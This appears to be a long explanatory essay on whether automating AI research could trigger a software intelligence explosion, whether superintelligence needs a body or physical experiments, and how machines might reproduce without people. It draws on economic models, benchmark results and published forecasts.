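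Other milestones fall between or near these thresholds. Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. In the table's terms, output without people would have to be above 75, well past the example of parity. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines its "Automated Coder" milestone in almost the same way as parity. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

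In 2026, Cotra judged that AI systems were just short of adequacy at AI research. She thought that if large teams of agents replaced every human researcher and engineer, they would probably get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. But she said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. Agents could already run for a long time, give instructions to other agents and leave notes for them, so tens of thousands of them might advance the field a little over several years, even while writing terrible code.

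Her estimate could be out of date, because she wrote it before the most recent models came out. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she admitted that her January forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative a month later. Anthropic found no part of its AI research in August that Claude did with little or no human involvement, but that doesn't settle whether AI research has reached adequacy. Adequacy depends on what agents could manage if they had to work without people, and a company has no reason to let them try while people do the work so much better. Cotra therefore doubts that it will be easy to tell when AI research reaches adequacy.

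The thresholds for AI research exclude the supply of chips and electricity, which Cotra treats as a separate sector. AI could therefore reach supremacy in research while people still built the chips and ran the power stations. It could also speed up research long before it reached adequacy, as tractors transformed farming without being able to farm alone.

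## Can software improvement alone lead to superintelligence?

Suppose AI systems took over all AI research and nobody added more chips. The systems would keep improving the software, meaning the algorithms, training methods and data behind each new model, and better software would make them better researchers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe this software feedback loop and two others, which run through chip design and chip production. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that the software loop could run quickly, because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once. Better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

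### What Good's argument leaves out

The idea goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

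Good's premises could all be true without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, followed by gains of 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. Good must also assume that designers get better faster than improvements get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and add that, even if ideas stay easy to find, the process may run short of inputs such as computing power for experiments.

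Good also starts with a machine that is already superintelligent by most definitions, so his argument is about what would happen after superintelligence is reached. Modern versions are about whether an AI that can do the work of human AI researchers would become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.

### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

Economists who study the loop often measure progress by software efficiency, the AI performance that developers get from a given amount of computing power, or compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

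Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done on it doubles. If r is 1, doubling efficiency takes as much new research as has been done so far. If r is 0.8, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4, to double efficiency. If r is 1.2, it has to grow by a factor of about 1.8.

If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, the same chips can do twice as much research each time efficiency doubles. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but research also goes twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

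| r | Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 24 months | 25 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is 0.8, progress keeps slowing but doesn't stop, and software reaches the thousandfold gain after 25 years. If that were enough for superintelligence, software alone could produce it without an explosion, though in practice companies would have built far more chips in the meantime. The value of r therefore mainly affects how quickly software could produce superintelligence.

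When r is above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter. With r at 1.2, infinitely many would fit into a little over nine years. This can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips can run only so fast. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, so it also matters how far software could improve before then.

Nobody knows where that limit is. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated it partly by asking people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, one author agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range they simulated, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

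### How well do we know r?

Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from historical estimates, mainly for computer vision, of how efficiency rose as the number of researchers grew. They then adjusted these estimates by judgment, for example because the supply of chips would no longer be growing. They set the range by dividing and multiplying the central figure by three.

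The ends of that range imply very different rates of progress. If r is 3.6, each doubling takes 0.61 times as long as the last, and ten of them take two and a half years. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and ten take almost 18,000 years. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is above 1 is only about 58%.

Chan and colleagues report somewhat higher estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1.

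Chan and colleagues use averages of these estimates to calculate how fast progress could become. Their equation has one parameter for how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once, and another for how much harder ideas get to find. Together, these parameters make each doubling take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress increases tenfold after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

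One of the averages implies, surprisingly, that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If we assume instead that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and keep r at about 1.4, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, so this assumption matters much less than whether r is really above 1.

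There is good reason to think the historical data overstate r. Researchers and chips increased together, so some gains credited to research may have depended on having more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains to models trained with a lot of compute but fairly small gains to models trained with little. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers couldn't keep getting gains that only appear at larger scales.

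Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only until they catch up with the available compute. They also give a reason to doubt that the real world works this way. Companies have kept adding chips, so they may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scales because they expected to use them there. If their stock of chips were fixed, they might look for and find a different kind.

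Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training and better tools for it to use. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. The count of researchers is also rough, because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in a field. They say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize.

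### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

The AI workforce could number in the millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If each run counts as one researcher's workday, those chips could run about 20 million AI researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and expert-level AI might need more computing power than today's models.

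The r model assumes that twice as much of this labor does twice as much research. But researchers also have to run experiments to test their ideas, and experiments use chips too. If a company had 20 million AI researchers and no extra chips, most of them might be stuck waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily labor can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function. With equal weights, it is

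Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is compute, L is labor and Y is the pace of research. The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 1 or more, the pace keeps rising as labor increases. If it is below 1, the pace has a ceiling however much labor the company adds.

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and one unit each of compute and labor gives a pace of 1. With the same compute, 9 units of labor raise the pace to 1.8, 99 units raise it to 1.98, and no amount of labor raises it above 2.

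| Elasticity σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | no ceiling |

Small differences in σ change the ceiling greatly. Research might not stay at the ceiling either, because once extra labor stops helping, ideas keep getting harder to find and progress slows again.

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software-only explosion, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. It argues that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. However, Epoch says it knows of no good estimate for AI research itself.

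### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can substitute for labor, whereas little change would mean research probably needs both together.

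In the basic version of their model, σ is 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. Compute and labor therefore look like good substitutes, and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the leading models get larger, experiments on models of similar size need more compute, and the price of each experiment has risen faster than wages. They calculated how many full-size experiments each company could run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labor and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers with no extra experiments would add nothing.

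The same 27 observations therefore suggest either that compute wouldn't hold research back or that it would do so completely, depending on the version used. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The basic one has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and the change was enormous.

The data on research compute are the weakest part. A news report put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimates of σ wouldn't change if the true ratio were different but constant. If it varied, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one from the second version, which uses the ratio as its number of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's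 research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but they give little reason to trust a ratio that is assumed to hold for a decade.

### Can better software make experiments cheaper?

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, had replied to Epoch a few months before these estimates came out. His best argument is that compute matters to research only because experiments use it. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. Both inputs to research then double, so neither becomes a bottleneck.

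Whitfill and Wu show that if only labor grows and σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. But if efficiency gains multiply labor and experiments equally, an explosion requires r to be above 1, just as it does when the two are good substitutes.

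A skeptic can reply that useful experiments require models close to the current best. Better algorithms reduce the compute any given experiment needs, but they also make the best models more capable, so a company is no closer to testing its ideas at full size. The dispute then depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but they may learn little from a small test of an idea that only helps in a large model.

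Davidson also points out that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on them, he says, it should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic version of the objection, but it is less conclusive than it sounds because the number of researchers grew over the same period and some of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from larger scale.

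He gives several reasons for not borrowing an elasticity from manufacturing. Those estimates often come from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of only about two, whereas AI labor might grow by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its top researcher instead of its median one. Finally, AI researchers can run smaller experiments, an option that has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

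These arguments show that 0.7 could easily be wrong, but they don't establish the correct value. Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed progress up by less than about thirtyfold, an assumption a skeptic would dispute. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

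### Faster research, but at what?

Training time could also slow the loop, because runs can take three months or more and a company might want to learn from one before starting the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that runs could become shorter as progress accelerates, since better algorithms have historically made training more efficient. Companies can also improve a model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far such methods could go.

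AI might improve only part of the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would still need half the original compute, so efficiency could only double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to produce "growth spurts", which could look like the start of an explosion for a while.

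*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples. The paper responds to a common complaint that AI takes only the low-hanging fruit. If the complaint is right, a new agent may produce an impressive burst of improvements and then leave the harder ones to people.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes more efficient software, which lets a company do more AI research on the same chips, from more capable software, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Research tasks complement one another in the paper's model, so a shortage of people for the remaining human tasks would slow the research as a whole. Running a million copies of an agent that can't choose a good research question wouldn't make up for that shortage.

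This loop would lead to superintelligence only if AI that got better at AI research also got better at everything else. But training algorithms are unusually easy to improve automatically, because a computer can measure whether a new one is faster. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might bring breakthroughs in mathematics and programming while progress remained slow in fields where success is harder to check or, as in much of biology, feedback has to come from the physical world.

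Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. A system that is extremely good at improving algorithms might discover one that learns new skills from very little data or keeps learning while people use it. Weak learning on the job is one of the main reasons current systems still need human help, so such a discovery could broaden their abilities quite suddenly. It is even harder to judge whether narrow research ability would be enough to find such an algorithm than to estimate the value of r.

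### Is AI already accelerating AI research?

AI companies use much more AI in their research than they used to. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison describes an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August.

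Some evidence also suggests that the systems' judgment is improving. In a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.

However, a company can spend heavily on AI and delegate much of its work to it without its models improving any faster. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Researchers who feel several times as productive could still be waiting for experiments, training runs and reviews.

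Cunningham and colleagues have made the most useful calculation so far. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and look for the point at which the software loop would keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They assume that r is 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. To keep progress at the same pace, a 4.5-point gain has to double the amount of research done, which is roughly 15% more research per point. Progress would accelerate if each point added more than that.

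To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

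Even the 9% is probably too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own productivity, and making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research as a whole four times as productive. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of up to tenfold when every part of the software is counted. Using tenfold in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Using an estimate of 2.5-fold, for the main stage of training at the largest scales, raises it to 18%. The loop probably isn't strong enough yet, mainly because the fourfold figure is so generous, but the margin is much less certain than comparing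 9% with 15% suggests.

The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but say newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

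Forecasts vary, partly because they cover different outcomes. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Even with such full automation, each successor could take longer to arrive than the last if r were below 1. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The METR forecasts predate all the 2026 evidence.

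A more direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute and measure how much each contributes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but concede it would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they thought doubling the researchers alone would make almost no difference, a software-only explosion would look unlikely, even with millions of excellent AI researchers.

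## Does superintelligence need a body?

The software feedback loop could run entirely inside data centers, with no robots or cameras. Some researchers doubt that anything with so little contact with the physical world could become very intelligent. They may have any of three claims in mind, which people often run together:

- Intelligence can arise only in something with a body that acts in the world. If so, better software in a data center would never be enough for superintelligence.
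- Intelligence needs data about the physical world. Robots could collect it, but so could cameras and other sensors, and a lot of video already exists.
- New science needs physical experiments. This could limit what a superintelligence discovers, but people could do the experiments for it.

Someone who rejects the claim about bodies can accept the other two and still think that AI could become superintelligent without robots.

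### Rodney Brooks's argument from robots and evolution

In 1990 most AI programs reasoned with symbols such as "box" and "banana". Programmers supplied the symbols, so the program never had to work out from a camera image what a banana was. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) argued that this approach was fundamentally flawed. His alternative, the physical grounding hypothesis, is that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. He took this to mean that the system must get all its knowledge from sensors and express its goals as physical action, so typed input and output would not be enough.

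Brooks built robots on this principle. One of them, Allen, had sonar and three layers of simple control. The lowest layer kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model." Allen could avoid people without a detailed internal map because it kept checking where they were.

Brooks also argued from evolution that language and reasoning must be "rather simple" once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and survive. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, humans 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so humans have existed for less than a thousandth of the history of life. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned a robot that would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience to do progressively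 more abstract tasks.

Brooks considered the objection that evolution sped up once it had produced symbols, so AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than his. That is good evidence about how to get a robot across a room, but it doesn't show that reasoning requires the ability to move. The evolutionary argument is also weak, since mathematicians may have appeared late only because mathematics did little for survival.

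Brooks said that evidence should decide whether his hypothesis was true, and language models have since provided some evidence against it. They have no bodies and learned mostly from text, yet Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics. They are a better counterexample than Stephen Hawking, because he grew up with a working body before his illness paralyzed him.

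A defender of Brooks could reply that the models get their grounding from the people with bodies who wrote the text. That may be true, but if AI can get grounding from data, it doesn't need a body of its own.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for computers, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often much easier. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Our ancestors' survival depended on moving and seeing, so evolution made us very good at both. Chess didn't matter to survival, and people are so bad at it that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best player ever, loses to programs that aren't very hard to write.

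Most definitions of superintelligence cover only intellectual work, so a machine could qualify without being able to clear a dinner table. Moravec's paradox therefore gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence is near, though people often cite it as one. It is a better argument against expecting capable household robots soon, but even there it is only a rule of thumb, since computers eventually became good at recognizing faces, which is also easy for people.

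### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs the startup AMI Labs, thinks language models are a dead end. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world." He wants to replace them with systems built around a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current state of the world and a possible action. Such a system can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the action with the best predicted result.

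LeCun says almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. This is too strong, because a language model can correctly predict in words what will happen if someone pushes a glass off a table. His argument is stronger for details that are hard to put into words, such as how tightly to grip the glass.

Predicting every detail would be hopeless, though. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to predict what other cars will do but not how each leaf beside the road will move. LeCun's proposed design therefore converts one piece of video into an abstract summary and learns to predict the summary of the next piece instead of its pixels.

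In his lecture slides *World Models*, LeCun (2026) compares the data available to a language model and a child. A typical model learns from 30 trillion tokens of text at about 3 bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has 2 million optic nerve fibers, each carrying about a byte per second, for a total of about 110 trillion bytes. The child has therefore taken in slightly more data than the model, although a person would need 400,000 years to read the model's text.

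Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is usually almost the same as the last. LeCun also mentions that an Airbus A380 has 25,000 sensors that each take 5,000 readings a second. At one byte per reading, the plane would collect as much data as the child's eyes in about ten days, but nobody thinks it would learn as much. Children born blind also weaken the comparison, since they become intelligent without this visual data. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun replies that they learn through touch. That may be right, but he gives no figure for how much data touch provides.

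Even if the comparison were sound, it would support training AI on video rather than giving it a body. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour. In 2022 he expected world models to learn "largely by passive observation, and less often by interaction", much as babies do in their first months.

Observation alone may not be enough. V-JEPA 2, a video model based on LeCun's design, was trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. Yet LeCun says no robot is close to as intelligent as a ten-year-old, who can load a dishwasher without training. So either current methods learn too little from each hour of video, or a system also needs practice at acting. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes an architecture that learns both by observing and by acting,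 and switches between the two. Some of the practice at acting could take place in a simulation.

Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labeled pictures and co-founded the startup World Labs, makes a similar case for what she calls spatial intelligence, which people use to park a car or catch keys. In *From Words to Worlds*, published in late 2025, she described language models as "wordsmiths in the dark" and reported that the best models that could also process images rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. They also couldn't navigate mazes or predict basic physics. Her examples are a year old, and GPT-6 Astra has since mastered unfamiliar games on a flat grid, though a grid is much simpler than a room full of objects.

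Neither Li nor LeCun makes a body a condition of intelligence. They agree that text leaves out too much, and both run companies that would benefit if investors believed it. They disagree about how to build a world model. Li wants it to generate consistent scenes that people can look at and explore, whereas LeCun says world models should not be generative. Li expects most of the training data to come from internet images and videos, with help from simulation, depth sensors and touch. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses SceniX, which her company, World Labs, bought in July 2026, partly to use simulation for training robots.

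### If AI can do every remote job, can it run a robot?

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, looks at the relationship from the other direction. He argues that sufficiently general intelligence would bring physical skill with it:

1. Suppose an AI can do every job that a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost.
2. Those jobs include mechanical engineering and animation. To do all of them, the AI must have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning, predicting how objects behave, and learning as it goes.
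3. Operating a machine takes the same abilities.
4. Machines can already do skilled physical work when a competent person controls them. Operators have handled radioactive material remotely since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated on patients through robots.
5. The AI could therefore do physical work too, if someone gave it suitable machines.

The weakest step is from the second to the third, because an AI could be excellent at mechanical engineering and animation and still be too slow or clumsy to control a robot's hand. An engineer can spend an afternoon on a drawing, and an animator can redo a movement until it looks right, but a robot that is about to drop a plate has a fraction of a second to react.

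Some remote jobs require fast physical control, such as flying a drone or operating one of Binder's remote manipulators. If "every remote job" includes these, the conclusion follows easily, because running a robot is then one of the jobs the AI can do by assumption. But the assumption is then so demanding that even an AI that had replaced every programmer, accountant and lawyer wouldn't meet it.

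Binder's historical examples show that a machine's body can be good enough for skilled work. He adds that people with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, manage to farm and weld. But those people, like the operators of remote manipulators, have a lifetime of experience in a body, and an AI would have to get the equivalent from somewhere. It could learn from recordings of people operating robots. Binder reports that robots trained in this way can fold laundry and assemble boxes. (How well robot hands work and how long they last is a separate problem.)

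His argument is stronger if the AI doesn't have to control the robot itself. Robotics engineers do much of their work at a computer, so an AI that could do every remote job could also write and train a robot's control software. Matching human engineers might not be enough, since they haven't solved the problem after decades of trying. But many thousands of tireless copies of the AI, with robots to test their work on, might make much faster progress.

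### Language models at the controls

Goldfeder and colleagues cite a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on an easier household job, bringing someone butter with a small wheeled robot that had no arms.

The model chose from a list of commands, such as driving a certain distance, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or sending a message, so it didn't have to control the motors directly. Each model tried six tasks, five times each. Three people also did the tasks through a web interface, with the same commands and no prior knowledge of the tasks or the building.

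| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one contains butter | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for the user to confirm they have taken the butter | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
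| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| **Average** | **40%** | **27%** | **95%** |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models. No model ever detected that the user had moved and then asked where to go. Grok 4 announced a delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later, too soon for anyone to have taken the butter. Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to get a better look at a bag, lost track of where it was and gave up.

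Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 specifically to reason about the physical world, and Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training didn't help. The evidence for that is thin, because the two Gemini models succeeded in 12 and 8 of their 30 attempts, and the robotics model may have been based on a smaller version of Gemini. The gap between the models and people is much larger, though three people are a small sample.

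These results are consistent with Binder's argument. The three people were doing a remote job, and a model that can't do that job doesn't yet meet his first assumption. He also says that current systems are not close to AGI. But in late 2025 the models failed at spatial planning and common sense even when someone else handled the motor control. Newer models might do much better, since the best ones in the test are now more than a year old.

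Motor control is another difficulty. Companies that build robots often use one model to plan and another to move the joints. Sharrock and colleagues say that the second model is the bottleneck in current demonstrations, such as unloading a dishwasher, and that the planner can be fairly small. If so, a much more intelligent planner wouldn't help much with those tasks. Fine motor control is also the skill that most remote jobs use least.

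Anthropic has tested whether a model can write a robot's software instead of steering the robot. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other, and only that team made substantial progress toward a dog that could retrieve a ball by itself.

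*Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone. It was about 20 times as fast as the previous year's best human team, which had used Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026). The robot dog still failed to fetch the ball.

The comparison is with amateurs, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so we can't tell how Claude would compare with professional roboticists. Even so, the programming became much faster in less than a year, while the physical task remained unfinished. This gives some support to the idea that AI could do the remote part of robotics, but it also shows that successful programming doesn't immediately produce a working robot.

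### Which discoveries need experiments?

A superintelligence with a perfect understanding of the physical world would still lack some facts about it. How much the missing facts matter depends on the field.

Mathematics needs no physical experiments, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on what the physical world is like. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. If the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, it will be the best example so far of what AI can help discover without a laboratory. AI research does need experiments, but they run on computer chips.

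Materials science is less suited to pure thought. Physicists know the equations that govern the electrons in a material, but solving them exactly takes too much computation for all but small systems. Researchers therefore use approximations and have to check the results against real samples. A better theorist might find better approximations and so need fewer samples, but someone would still have to find out whether a factory could make the material cheaply and whether it would crack after a year of use.

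Biology depends on experiments even more, because nobody has a complete set of equations for a cell or a patient. AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins without a new experiment for each one, but it was trained on structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. Knowing a protein's shape also isn't enough to determine whether a drug that binds to it is safe. A trial to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer is.

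Intelligence can still greatly reduce the number of experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds works, and each is equally likely to be the one. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. If the compounds can be mixed without affecting one another, a researcher can test half of them together, see which half contains the one that works, and repeat with that half. That takes about ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With only yes-or-no results, even a superintelligence couldn't do much better unless it already had reason to rule out most of the compounds.

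Li wrote in late 2025 that the dream of massively faster research into diseases, new materials and particle physics was "largely unfulfilled". She blames AI's lack of spatial intelligence, and LeCun hopes that world models will help with materials science and catalysis. But a shortage of experiments would also explain why research hasn't sped up as much as hoped. Better world models should speed these fields up even without more laboratory capacity if Li is right, but will mostly produce more ideas to test if experiments are the main constraint.

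Li credits spatial intelligence for the discovery of DNA's structure, which James Watson and Francis Crick found by rearranging metal models. But they relied on X-ray images that Rosalind Franklin and her colleagues had made. An AI could do the modeling while people in a laboratory did the experimental work.

The need for experiments limits how quickly a superintelligence could make some discoveries, just as it limits human scientists. An AI that learned far more from the same laboratory results than any human scientist did would be superintelligent at science, even if it had to wait for the results. Binder's forecast of rapid industrial growth doesn't depend on new discoveries, because he assumes that robots would use existing production methods.

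## What would machines need to reproduce without people?

Factories can already make every machine needed to produce chips, robots and electricity, but people work at almost every stage. To reproduce without people, machines would have to make all their own parts, assemble them, and have the knowledge to do both.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the common argument against this that he answered. According to that argument, an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars could make an assembly line, so machines may only be able to make things simpler than themselves.

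### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Von Neumann imagined a machine moving around in a "sea" of spare parts. It has four components:

- The constructor can build any machine from the spare parts if it has a description of that machine.
- The copier can duplicate any description.
- The controller starts the constructor and the copier at the right times.
- The tape holds a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

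The controller starts the constructor, which follows the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. The new machine can now make another.

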